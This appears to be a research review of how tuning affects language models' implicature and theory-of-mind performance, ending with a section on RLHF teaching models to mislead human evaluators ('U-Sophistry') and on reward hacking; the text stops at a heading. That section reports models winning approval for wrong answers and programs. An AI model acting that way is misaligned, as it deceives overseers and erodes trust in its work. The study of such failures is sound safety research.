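
Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges in which the reply implies either yes or no. They turned each exchange into two texts. One gave Esther's question and Juan's reply and added that the reply "means no". The other was identical except that it ended in "yes". A model got the item right if

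probability of the text with the coherent ending > probability of the text with the reversed ending

Only the last word differs, so the result depends on which of the two words the model assigns a higher probability after the same opening. The model doesn't have to write an answer, so a base model's rambling doesn't lower its score. The team could not obtain probabilities for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it had those models write "yes" or "no" instead.

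The team tested every item in six wordings and also tried prompts with solved examples. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Five people answered each item and averaged 86.2%.

The models fell into four groups. The first had only gone through pretraining. The second was BlenderBot, which its developers had tuned on conversations. The third contained T0 and Flan-T5, whose developers had tuned them on many benchmarks, with one instruction for each benchmark that stayed the same for all its examples. The fourth contained commercial models from OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, which had trained on examples that each came with their own instruction. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

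| Model | Tuning data | No examples | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | none | 57.7 | 65.7 | 68.7 |
| Cohere base 52B | none | 58.5 | 63.0 | 65.1 |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | conversations | 53.4 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| T0 11B | one instruction per benchmark | 55.6 | 47.8 | 47.0 |
| Flan-T5 11B | one instruction per benchmark | 60.8 | 57.4 | 61.7 |
| Cohere command 52B | one instruction per example | 60.2 | 72.8 | 75.4 |
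| OpenAI text-davinci-001 | one instruction per example | 72.3 | 72.7 | 74.5 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003 | one instruction per example | 71.2 | 74.3 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4 | one instruction per example | 81.8 | 82.3 | 82.0 |

Tuning alone wasn't enough to make models good at interpreting implicature. BlenderBot did little better than guessing, even though it was trained on conversations. Flan-T5 stayed near 60%, and T0 did worse when the prompt contained examples. The models tuned with a separate instruction for each training example scored between 70% and 82%, except for Cohere's model when the prompt contained no examples.

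Ruis and colleagues suggest that the variety of tasks explains the difference. If thousands of training examples share one instruction, a model can learn to recognise the benchmark and make little use of the instruction's wording. When every example has a new instruction, the model has to infer what this particular writer wants, which is closer to what Esther does with Juan's reply. The result also fits InstructGPT's evaluation, in which raters much preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 models tuned on benchmark collections.

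However, the groups differed in more than their instructions. T0 and Flan-T5 had 11 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models in the test. Size also mattered within the fourth group, where the smallest model in OpenAI's text-001 series scored 56.5% without examples and the largest, text-davinci-001, scored 72.3%. OpenAI had not published how it trained these models, so other parts of their training may have helped. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain of the cause without a controlled experiment.

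### What the solved examples contributed

The two Cohere models come closest to a controlled comparison, because the company made the command model by tuning the base model. The tuned model led by 1.7 points with no examples in the prompt, 9.8 points with one, and 10.3 points with five.

One example of an implicature is unlikely to teach a model how to understand implicatures. Ruis and colleagues think that the tuned model had a poor balance between "yes" and "no" until an example showed it the format. Suppose the wording of a prompt makes "yes" four times as likely as "no" before the model sees Juan's reply. The reply has to shift the odds towards "no" by a factor of more than four. If it shifts them by a factor of three, the model fails the item even though the reply moved the odds in the right direction.

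The team tested this explanation by putting random yes-or-no labels on the solved examples for Cohere's command model and text-davinci-001. Accuracy did not fall, so the models had learned the form of the answer from the examples and must have got the ability to choose the right one from somewhere else.

Adding examples to the prompt also narrows the gap between GPT-3 and text-davinci-001, from 14.6 points with no examples to 5.8 with five. A short prompt could therefore supply more than half of the apparent benefit of tuning. The remaining gap, and the 10-point gap between the Cohere models, could be a real improvement in inferring implied meaning, though five examples may not bring out everything a base model can do.

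### Explaining why a speaker chose a reply

In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of undisclosed training by testing open models. They tested six models from the OLMo 2, OLMoE and Llama 3.1 families after pretraining, after instruction tuning and after DPO. They also tested four Qwen3 base models, for a total of 22 model versions.

They also replaced the yes-or-no question with a request for an explanation. In one item of their dataset, ALTPRAG, two colleagues are leaving work on a Friday, and one asks whether the other is going to the gym. The other could reply "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up" or "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, but the first is open and sincere, while the second is a joke that suggests the two know each other well. The model had to explain the intention behind one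 reply and why a speaker might prefer it to the other.

GPT-4o wrote the replies and the reference explanations. Three of the researchers checked them and kept 650 of 1,298 items, using each item twice, once for each reply. At every training stage, the models received the same URIAL prompt, which helps base models respond like assistants. GPT-4.1 then graded the explanations from 1 to 10 against the references. In a separate comparison, it chose the better of two explanations written by the same model at different training stages.

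Base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters averaged about 6 out of 10, and DPO models generally scored 8 or more. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, GPT-4.1 chose the instruction-tuned version over the base model in 73.1% of comparisons, and the DPO version over the base model in 89.2%.

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was an exception. Its base version won 56.7% of the comparisons with its instruction-tuned version. The DPO version beat the instruction-tuned version 92.3% of the time and the base version 85.8% of the time. Training a strong base model to imitate example answers can apparently make its explanations worse, at least according to this judge, and training on preferences can then make them better than the base model's.

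Yu and colleagues also repeated the yes-or-no test on newer base models, without solved examples. The three OLMo 2 base models scored between 70.5% and 75.5%, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters scored between 63.8% and 69.5%. A base model with 7 billion parameters was about as accurate as the tuned text-davinci-001. Ruis and colleagues had extrapolated from GPT-3's results that a base model would need about 642 billion parameters to reach human accuracy. The newer scores suggest that better pretraining can make up for much of that size.

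This is strong evidence against the idea that only instruction tuning can give a model this ability. It doesn't show that ordinary web text is enough, because newer base models may have seen instruction data during pretraining or mid-training. Some models may also have trained on the test exchanges, which come from a dataset published in 2020.

### Better inferences or better explanations

The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. To get a high grade from GPT-4.1, a model has to understand the reply and write a full explanation that resembles the reference. Tuning could therefore raise the grade by improving only the writing.

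In one published example, a house painter asks his brother to move a ladder, and the brother can answer "Sure thing, I'll get it out of your way right now" or "Didn't realize it was in your way. I'll move it now." The base version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 generated the false claim that the second reply was not necessarily an offer to move the ladder. The instruction-tuned version avoided this mistake only because its output left out the second reply. The DPO version's output covered both replies and described the social effect of each.

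The judge may also favour polished writing. Yu and colleagues found that its grades correlated with human grades at 0.85 for the base models' explanations but only 0.65 for the DPO models' explanations, which had received the highest grades.

Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, came closest to measuring inference separately. They used items from the same dataset as Ruis and colleagues and followed several models through their training stages. Every checkpoint received the same four solved examples, and the team compared the probabilities of the answers without letting the model reason or explain anything. The scores are in per cent:

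| Stage | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B Think | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.8 | 67.0 | not tested |
| Instruction tuning | 73.3 | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| DPO | 70.5 | 75.1 | 73.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 74.7 | 75.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 appears in both studies. After DPO, its explanations beat the base version's 89.2% of the time, but its accuracy on indirect answers was only 0.7 points higher. Tuning seems to have improved this model's explanations much more than the inferences behind them.

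Olmo 3 improved by almost 10 points during instruction tuning, which used examples with written-out reasoning. Since the test did not let the model reason before answering, the training must have changed its immediate answers. DPO and reinforcement learning added no further gain. When developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, which had scored 67.0%, it finished between 66.0% and 70.5%, depending on the type of task they rewarded. These results support Ruis and colleagues on the importance of the tuning examples, and Yu and colleagues on how much the base model can already do.

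The differences are small enough to warrant some caution. On items from this dataset, Kou and colleagues measured a gain of 6.5 points when they turned on reasoning in Qwen3-8B, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.1 to 14.7, which includes zero. Solved examples may also have put the tuned checkpoints at a disadvantage. Qwen3-8B is a tuned model, and with reasoning turned off it scored 79.7% without examples and 71.9% with five.

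Scores based on probabilities can also understate a tuned model's ability. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested inferences such as the one from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". The tuned Qwen2 models did very badly when Cho compared the probabilities of the two possible conclusions, but often did almost perfectly when prompted to choose one. Across models, the two methods generally agreed only weakly. In *FreqBLiMP* (2026), which tested grammar, instruction tuning lowered accuracy measured from the probabilities of bare sentences, but could make the models' judgements easier to obtain with a question. The checkpoint comparison is less exposed to this problem because it measured the probability of an answer after a question, but it could still understate the effect of tuning.

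### Whether explaining helps a model to infer

Asking a tuned model to explain its reasoning before it answers sometimes makes the answer more accurate, as it should if the model can use the explanation to find the right meaning. When Ruis and colleagues asked models to reason first, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.5%, about the human average, but the older text-davinci-001's fell from 74.5% to 67.3%. In one test item, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it," which implies that there is one. GPT-4 got this item wrong in all six wordings when it answered directly, but right in five of them when it reasoned first.

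In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) found that explaining before answering gave models almost no benefit on harder items. They used GPT-4o to write situations in which the same question has different implications. For example, a timid guest who asks "Don't you feel cold?" next to an open window probably wants the host to close it. Models had to choose among five interpretations. On 400 difficult items, the best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 67% with or without explaining first, while people averaged 88%. The gap is probably larger than it would be on ordinary items, because the researchers chose many of the difficult ones because people and models disagreed on them. GPT-4o could write plausible situations of this kind, but on the difficult items it chose the interpretation that people preferred only 62% of the time.

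Its errors and those of the other models often came from reading too much into a situation. When an older sibling offered to carry some of a younger one's heavy shopping, people took the offer as friendly, but a model chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In other tests, models are too literal. *PILAPS* (Cao, Korhonen and Liu, 2026) found that on longer dialogues from television comedies, taking a remark at face value accounted for a larger share of the models' errors than of people's.

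Cao and colleagues also gave eight tuned models 718 yes-or-no items from the dataset Ruis and colleagues used, with built-in reasoning turned off or minimized. In English, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 85.8%, close to the earlier human average, while the other seven scored between 62.6% and 75.1%. Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 64.9%, less than a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. Several of the tuned models did no better than the OLMo 2 base models did in Yu and colleagues' test, although the prompts and scoring differed.

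Tuning can also affect different kinds of implicature in opposite ways. "I have to work" means "no" only in the right context, whereas "some" suggests "not all" in most contexts. Kou and colleagues asked models whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. The Olmo 3 base model drew this conclusion 75.6% of the time. After instruction tuning, it did so only 39.7% of the time, even though the same training had made it better at understanding indirect answers. In Tülu 3, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during DPO. Most listeners would draw the conclusion, but the more literal answer isn't wrong, since "some" is logically compatible with "all".

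## Theory-of-mind tests and the idea that tuning rewards cooperation

To see that "I have to work" means no, Esther has to consider what Juan wants her to understand. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the general ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others. Some researchers think that tuning strengthens this ability in language models, because people reward answers that take their point of view into account.

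The standard measure is the false-belief test. In its best-known version, Sally puts a ball in her box and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the ball to her own basket. The child being tested then has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who says "in the box" has separated what Sally believes from what is true. When Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner tried a similar story in the early 1980s, none of the 3- to 4-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds.

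### Eleven models and 73 children

The hypothesis about tuning comes from *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2023), which compared 11 models with 73 Dutch and international schoolchildren. Four were base models, including the original GPT-3, and seven were tuned, including GPT-4.

The 37 children aged 7 or 8 took two of the three tests. One was the Sally-Anne test, with an added, harder story about what Sally thinks Anne believes. The other, Strange Stories, has questions about why people say things that aren't literally true. In one story, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a pile of books and says she is happy with them. The 36 children aged 9 or 10 took the Imposing Memory test, which has true-or-false questions about nested states of mind, such as whether Helen thought Sam did not believe that she knew where a shop was. The team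 also wrote new versions of the stories in the first two tests, so that models could not rely only on having seen the originals.

No base model's average score across all the tests reached the children's level. Only large tuned models came close to that level or exceeded it, and GPT-4 scored far higher than the rest.

The simple Sally-Anne story was an exception, because three of the four base models did better on it than the children, who averaged 0.45 out of 1. But two thirds of the points were for explaining the answer, and the children had to type their explanations. The team also gave the base models the correct answer before asking them to explain it, because these models went off topic so often. The children and the tuned models had to explain their own answers, even when those were wrong.

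### The cooperative-reward hypothesis

Van Duijn and colleagues explain the gap between base and tuned models by analogy with human development. They argue that human communication is cooperative, and that people must be able and willing to consider what others know and want in order to make sense to each other. Children learn to do this partly because they are rewarded with successful conversations when they take the other person's perspective and risk being left out when they don't. In this account, instruction tuning similarly rewards a model for responses that suit the person and the context, and penalises responses that don't. It may therefore improve the model's ability to take account of another perspective, which theory-of-mind tests also require.

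Van Duijn and colleagues think that models acquire most of their capacities in pretraining, and that tuning trains them to use those capacities appropriately.

The weakest step in the argument is from helpfulness to perspective-taking in general. A rater rewards a model for working out what the rater wants. Sally is a character in a story, and nobody in the conversation needs the model to share her mistaken view of where the ball is. A model could become much better at serving users without becoming better at tracking what an absent character has seen. The analogy also fits some of the tuned models poorly. Flan-T5, for example, learned from benchmark tasks with fixed instructions, not from people's reactions to its answers.

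The comparison can't show whether tuning made the difference. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) point out in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that only one pair consisted of a base model and its own tuned version. That pair was Falcon, which had 7 billion parameters and was one of the weakest models in the study. The other base and tuned models differed in size, training data or developer.

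The prompts also differed, with tuned models answering questions much like the children's and base models completing sentences such as "Sally will look for the ball in the". One tuned version of GPT-3 did badly on the Sally-Anne stories, although it had done well in an earlier study. Van Duijn and colleagues think this is because the earlier study let it complete sentences. They also suggest that long prompts may have disadvantaged the base models, especially on the Imposing Memory test.

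### A balanced test of open models

Three years later, members of the same group tested the hypothesis on 17 open models from six families (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026, *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*). They gave base and tuned versions the same text and compared the probabilities each version gave to two possible next words.

In one story, Ed puts his keys in the hall, and Seana later moves them to the study. In the false-belief version, Ed doesn't see her do it, so he should expect the keys to be in the hall. In the true-belief version, he watches her and should expect them to be in the study. The text ends with either "Ed thinks the keys are in the" or "Ed goes to get the keys from the". The items also vary the order in which they mention the two places, so a model that always picks the last place mentioned gets only half right. There are 192 items,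 made up of 12 stories in 16 versions each.

The true-belief items are an important control. A model that has learned to name the original place whenever someone moves an object will get every false-belief item right without tracking what Ed saw, but it will get every true-belief item wrong.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues analysed the answers with a logistic regression, which describes the effect of each factor as a change in log-odds. If p is the probability of a correct answer, then

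log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

and a coefficient β multiplies the odds, p / (1 − p), by exp(β). Compared with base models, instruction-tuned models had a coefficient of 0.33 and reasoning models, which have further training in working through problems step by step, had one of 0.74. These multiply the odds by 1.39 and 2.10. If a base model is right 60% of the time, its odds are 1.5, so the coefficients would raise its accuracy to about 68% and 76%. The same coefficient matters less near the top of the scale. For a model that is already right 95% of the time, 0.33 adds only about 1.4 points.

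Both estimates are uncertain, particularly the one for reasoning models, which came from only two model families. Its 95% credible interval runs from 0.10 to 1.39, so the effect might be anywhere from a 10% increase in the odds to a quadrupling.

The wording of the last sentence had a larger effect. Replacing "thinks" with "goes to get" lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 1.11 on false-belief items and raised them by 0.96 on true-belief items (−1.11 plus an interaction term of 2.07). If accuracy started at 60%, it would fall to 33% on false beliefs and rise to 80% on true ones. "Thinks" makes models more likely to name the original place, which is the right answer only if the character missed the move.

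Kouwenhoven and colleagues describe 0.33 and 0.74 as overall gains, but they may be narrower than that. In a regression with interaction terms, the default coding in the software they used would make both figures apply only to false-belief items with "thinks", and the other coefficients fit this reading. The effects on the other items would then be as follows:

| Change in log-odds compared with base models | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
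|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | +0.33 | +0.74 |
| False belief, "goes to get" | +0.33 + 0.37 = +0.70 | +0.74 − 1.09 = −0.35 |
| True belief, "thinks" | not reported | +0.74 − 0.93 = −0.19 |

On either reading, instruction tuning makes the models depend less on "thinks" when the belief is false, and reasoning training makes them depend on it more. The team measured only the probability of the next word, so the result for the reasoning models describes their immediate answers, not what they can do when they reason through the story first.

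In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open models on the same 192 items and found no clear benefit from instruction tuning. Only size predicted accuracy, which rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored highest, at 74.5%, and its base version did as well as its tuned versions. When the team put the items to the tuned models as questions in their usual chat format, average accuracy rose only from 59.4% to 62%.

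The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because Trott and colleagues had only one accuracy score per model and could easily have missed a small effect. Their averages imply that the base models scored about 53%, six points below the tuned ones when both completed sentences, but the base group included the older Pythia models, which had no tuned counterparts in the test.

People are also more likely to name the original place after "thinks". Trott and colleagues tested 613 people and found that the effect was about as large as the average across the models. One explanation is that "Ed thinks the keys are in the hall" suggests that they may not be there, since a speaker who was sure would usually say "knows". A model could learn this from how people use the word, so the bias isn't by itself a sign that models lack theory of mind. The larger difference between people and models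 is that people paid much more attention to whether the character had seen the move. They answered 82.7% of the items correctly.

### When the pattern appears in training

OLMo 2's intermediate checkpoints are public, so Kouwenhoven and colleagues could follow the pattern through training. They tested 50 pretraining checkpoints for each of four model sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80% on a broad grammar test within 25 billion tokens, but it needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief items. Its belief scores kept fluctuating after that, while its grammar scores remained stable.

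By the end of pretraining, the models already depended heavily on the wording. These are their accuracies at that point, in per cent:

| Parameters | False belief, "goes to get" | True belief, "goes to get" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25.0 | 77.1 | 29.2 | 75.0 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 | 100.0 | 56.2 | 68.8 |
| 13 billion | 54.2 | 89.6 | 93.8 | 18.8 |
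| 32 billion | 83.3 | 75.0 | 97.9 | 35.4 |

With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model scored very well on false-belief items, but it also named the original place in 81% of the true-belief items, where the character had watched the object move. Whether the character saw the move changed how often the model named the original place by only about 13 percentage points.

The same calculation for "goes to get" shows more clearly what the larger models had learned. A model that ignores what the character saw will name the original place equally often in both conditions, so the difference will be zero. The differences were 2 and 4 points for the two smaller models, but 44 and 58 for the two larger ones. So the larger base models did respond to what the character had seen, even though the wording could hide it.

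This sensitivity can't come from instruction tuning or reward training, because the models had not yet gone through either. These checkpoints also precede mid-training, when OLMo 2's developers added a large collection of instruction data. Mid-training made no clear difference to the scores. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found no sign of the test items in the training data, but web text contains many discussions of the Sally-Anne test, so the models may have learned how such stories usually go.

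Post-training changed this pattern but did not remove it. Instruction tuning and DPO somewhat improved the smaller models' accuracy on false beliefs. Accuracy on true beliefs fell clearly in the largest model and, with "goes to get", in the smallest, but otherwise changed little. If tuning had taught the models to follow a character's perspective, accuracy should have improved on both kinds of item.

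### Steering a model with the difference between two wordings

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran a steering experiment to test whether the wording causes these answers. They took the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters and recorded its activations, the numbers with which each layer represents the text, at the last token of each item. They then subtracted the activations for the "goes to get" version from those for the otherwise identical "thinks" version. The average difference was a direction they could add to or subtract from the model's activations while it processed another story. They calculated the direction for each story from the other 11, so it could not contain information about that story.

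Adding the direction to "goes to get" items raised accuracy on false beliefs and lowered it on true ones, just as the word "thinks" does. Subtracting it had the opposite effect, both on these items and on items with "thinks" in the text. The effect was strongest in layers 10 to 12.

Adding the direction to false-belief items that already contained "thinks" made the model slightly worse, which fits less well. Perhaps its accuracy was already near the maximum and the change disrupted its processing. The two wordings also differ in more than the verb, since one describes a belief and the other an action. The experiment shows that this model represents the difference between them in a way that influences its answers, but not that it uses a general concept of belief. It also covers only one model and one pair of wordings.

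### A narrower version of the hypothesis

Tuning could still make models better at understanding the person they are talking to. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) compared five Llama and Mistral base models with their tuned versions. It used identical prompts and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct one of two options.

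Tuning raised the score for plain comprehension questions in all five pairs, by 0.05 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also raised the score for hints in four of the five, by 0.11 to 0.17. In one hint item, George interrupts a colleague's business talk to say that his subway journey was long and hot, and the model has to infer that he wants to rest first. But tuning lowered the score in all five pairs on stories where a character doesn't know something important. For example, Lisa buys a herbal tea without knowing that it contains a toxic dose of a sedative herb. She will probably drink it, but tuning made models more likely to predict that characters in such stories would act on the hidden danger, for instance by returning the tea.

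Safety training may partly explain this, since a model that has learned to recommend the responsible action might choose it even when asked what an uninformed person will do. There were only 14 items about hints and 20 about comprehension, and the prompts didn't use the tuned models' chat format. Still, the contrast fits the hypothesis only if tuning mainly rewards attention to what a speaker wants. The implicature results support this reading, since tuning often improves answers about what a speaker meant.

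*Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar split when models interacted repeatedly with a partner. It measured how well a model predicts the partner's behaviour separately from how well the model adapts its own. The chat versions of Llama 2 tended to predict less accurately than the base versions but act more successfully. None of the models acted nearly as well as a simple program that counted the partner's past moves, so this kind of cooperation was still weak.

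### What a theory-of-mind score measures

Hu and colleagues argue that people disagree about whether models have theory of mind partly because they mean different things by it. Some only require a model to give the same answers as people, while others want it to reach those answers through a similar computation. Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a table of stored products, which can give the right answer to every multiplication problem it contains without multiplying. Extending the table whenever it fails would raise its score without changing how it works, and they worry that developers of closed models do something similar when they train on published test items.

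A model can also answer correctly without considering anyone's beliefs. If Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there.

Failures are also hard to interpret. In another common test, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who can't see inside reads the label. When researchers made the bag transparent, several models still predicted that she would expect chocolate. But the new version also requires the model to work out what transparency implies, and people do worse on such items too, though not as badly as models. Hu and colleagues add that tuning could cause some of these mistakes. A cooperative reader assumes that a writer mentions things for a reason, so a model tuned to be cooperative may give a misleading label too much weight. The training that van Duijn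 and colleagues expected to help could therefore lower a model's score.

The 2023 tests are now too easy for the best models. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, repeated them with several reasoning models, and GPT-5 made only one partial mistake. Claude solved every Sally-Anne item with reasoning on or off, but when the researchers changed the stories to mislead it, it did better with reasoning on. They conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach. However, they tested no base models. Claude's base model is not open to outside researchers, and they left comparisons with available base models, such as the one behind DeepSeek's R1, to later work.

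Every model failed on one of the new stories. Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. The flower is in plain view, so Adu should see it when he comes back. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues also cite scores showing that false-belief questions can be misleading on their own. On a set of rewritten Sally-Anne stories, OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview answered all the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which doesn't have o1-preview's reasoning training, scored 38.5% on the false-belief questions and 80.5% on the true-belief ones.

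### Training on theory-of-mind tasks with reward

Some researchers have rewarded models directly for correct answers about beliefs, and the first results looked like strong evidence that reward can create an ability. In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025), a model with half a billion parameters improved from 23.8% to 85.8% on fourth-order questions, which ask about characters' beliefs about each other's beliefs, nested four levels deep, after training only on questions with up to three levels. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) found larger gains on fourth-order questions than on the simpler ones in the training data, but concluded that the models had not learned a general ability.

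Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found a likely explanation. Both studies had used Hi-ToM, a set of generated stories in which characters enter and leave rooms while objects move. They noticed that a model they had trained on Hi-ToM did better on third- and fourth-order questions than on easier ones, and that its reasoning made little sense. For 99% of these harder questions, the correct answer is the place where the object was when the outermost character in the chain of beliefs left the scene. A very small model can learn this rule, which requires no reasoning about what the other characters think.

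They then checked eight popular datasets and found shortcuts in four, including every one on which the two earlier studies reported gains. Training on such data could make a model worse on other datasets. When they rewarded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for correct answers on ExploreToM, one of the four, its score there rose from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its score on Hi-ToM, which has a different shortcut, fell from 43.6% to 35.3%.

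Reward training did much better on data without obvious shortcuts. These are the same model's scores on OpenToM, a set of questions about longer stories:

| Training | Accuracy on OpenToM |
|---|---|
| None | 46.4% |
| Supervised, answers only | 83.1% |
| Reward, without written reasoning | 78.7% |
| Reward, with written reasoning | 89.1% |

Training with reward and reasoning on OpenToM also raised the model's score on another dataset, ToMATO, from 67.5% to 70.4%, whereas supervised training lowered it to 56.8%. When Zhong and colleagues changed a few words in the OpenToM stories so that the right answer changed too, the reward-trained model's score fell by 7.9 points and the supervised model's by 17.1.

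Reward without written reasoning did worse than supervised training, so reward alone doesn't explain the advantage. The supervised examples contained no reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show whether imitating good reasoning would have worked as well. The gain on ToMATO was also much smaller than the gain of almost 43 points on OpenToM, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to one kind of question.

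Another experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that, before reward training, the model could already use much of the reasoning that the training taught it to produce. They took the trained model's written reasoning, removed the final answers and gave the rest to the model from before reward training. Its accuracy rose from 46.4% to 74.7%, although the reasoning may have given away many of the answers. This earlier model had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment doesn't show what a base model could do with the same help.

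*Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Models may correctly infer what a character believes but fail to use that belief when they predict what the character will do. Oh and colleagues used reward to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write short if-then rules that connect what a character perceives with how the character acts. Across four benchmarks, this worked better than prompting, supervised training or free-form reasoning. Rules from the models with at least 3 billion parameters also improved GPT-4o-mini's answers, so at least part of the benefit came from the rules themselves.

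## When human feedback raises approval but not correctness

In the theory-of-mind experiments, a model earned its reward by matching a known right answer. Human feedback comes from people who often can't check the answer, so a response only has to look right to them. A model can then earn more reward by being right more often or by being more convincing when it is wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, hired people to judge answers a model gave before and after reward training, on tasks with known right answers. People approved more answers after training, but hardly any more were correct. This supports one of the three readings of what reward does, that it changes only how the answers look.

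### Correctness, judgement and the training reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish between true correctness, human judgement and the training reward. True correctness is what the developers want, and in these experiments an answer key or a full set of program tests determined it. Human judgement is whether a person with limited time thinks the answer is right. The training reward is the automatic score that the optimiser uses, because paying people to judge every answer during training would cost too much.

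A reward model is trained to predict human judgements, which only approximate correctness. It can therefore learn people's biases, such as a preference for assertive or long answers, and it may also inherit preferences from its own base model.

Models often find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In many known cases the trick is obvious. A boat in a video game went round in circles hitting the same target, and a summarisation model got high scores for barely readable text. A developer who looked at a few outputs would notice both. But if human judgment has the same weakness as the reward, the developer may be fooled too. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because earlier researchers had mostly studied models that they had deliberately trained or prompted to mislead.

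### The two tasks and the people who judged them

The first task was answering questions about passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, and the team cut the four answer options to two, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The model had to choose an option and argue for it. The team tuned the base version of Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, on 531 example answers with arguments. They then ran reinforcement learning with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of about 8,500 answers with arguments on this task. The other had learned from about 38,700 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.

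The second task was programming. The team tuned the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on 2,148 correct solutions to problems from the APPS benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. The team had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so it simulated one. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 on average. The team therefore gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The correlation between this simulated reward and human judgements was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different people's judgements (0.63). Correctness correlated with human judgements at only 0.49.

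In the final evaluation, 35 freelancers judged the answers about passages and had three minutes for each. Most of them described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run the code on tests they wrote themselves. The team had first hired 45 people for the passages and 20 for the programs, then dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a trial round. The evaluators earned more for correct judgements, didn't know which version of the model they were judging, and never saw the same question twice. They covered 250 questions for each task.

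### More approval and more errors

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. These are the other results, in per cent or percentage points:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Passages, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

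The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after reward training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the change. After reward training, evaluators in the first setting were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance, even though the team counted "not sure" as a rejection.

The figures also reveal roughly where the extra approvals went. An evaluator can make a mistake by approving a wrong answer or by rejecting a right one. If the share of right answers stays the same, then

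change in approved wrong answers = (change in approval + change in error rate) / 2

change in approved right answers = (change in approval − change in error rate) / 2

For programming, the first formula gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14.4 points, and the second gives almost zero, so nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. With the Chatbot Arena reward, wrong answers account for 8.4 of the 9.4 points. With the task-specific reward, approvals of wrong answers rose by 10.8 points and approvals of right answers fell by 4.8, so the evaluators also became worse at recognising a right answer.

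Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators could explain the result, but between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the model after reward training. They didn't put in less effort either. The freelancers used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after reward training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. On the passages, evaluators accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence. On the programs, they mostly chose 75% confidence, perhaps because they knew how hard it is to rule out every bug.

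### What the models learned to do

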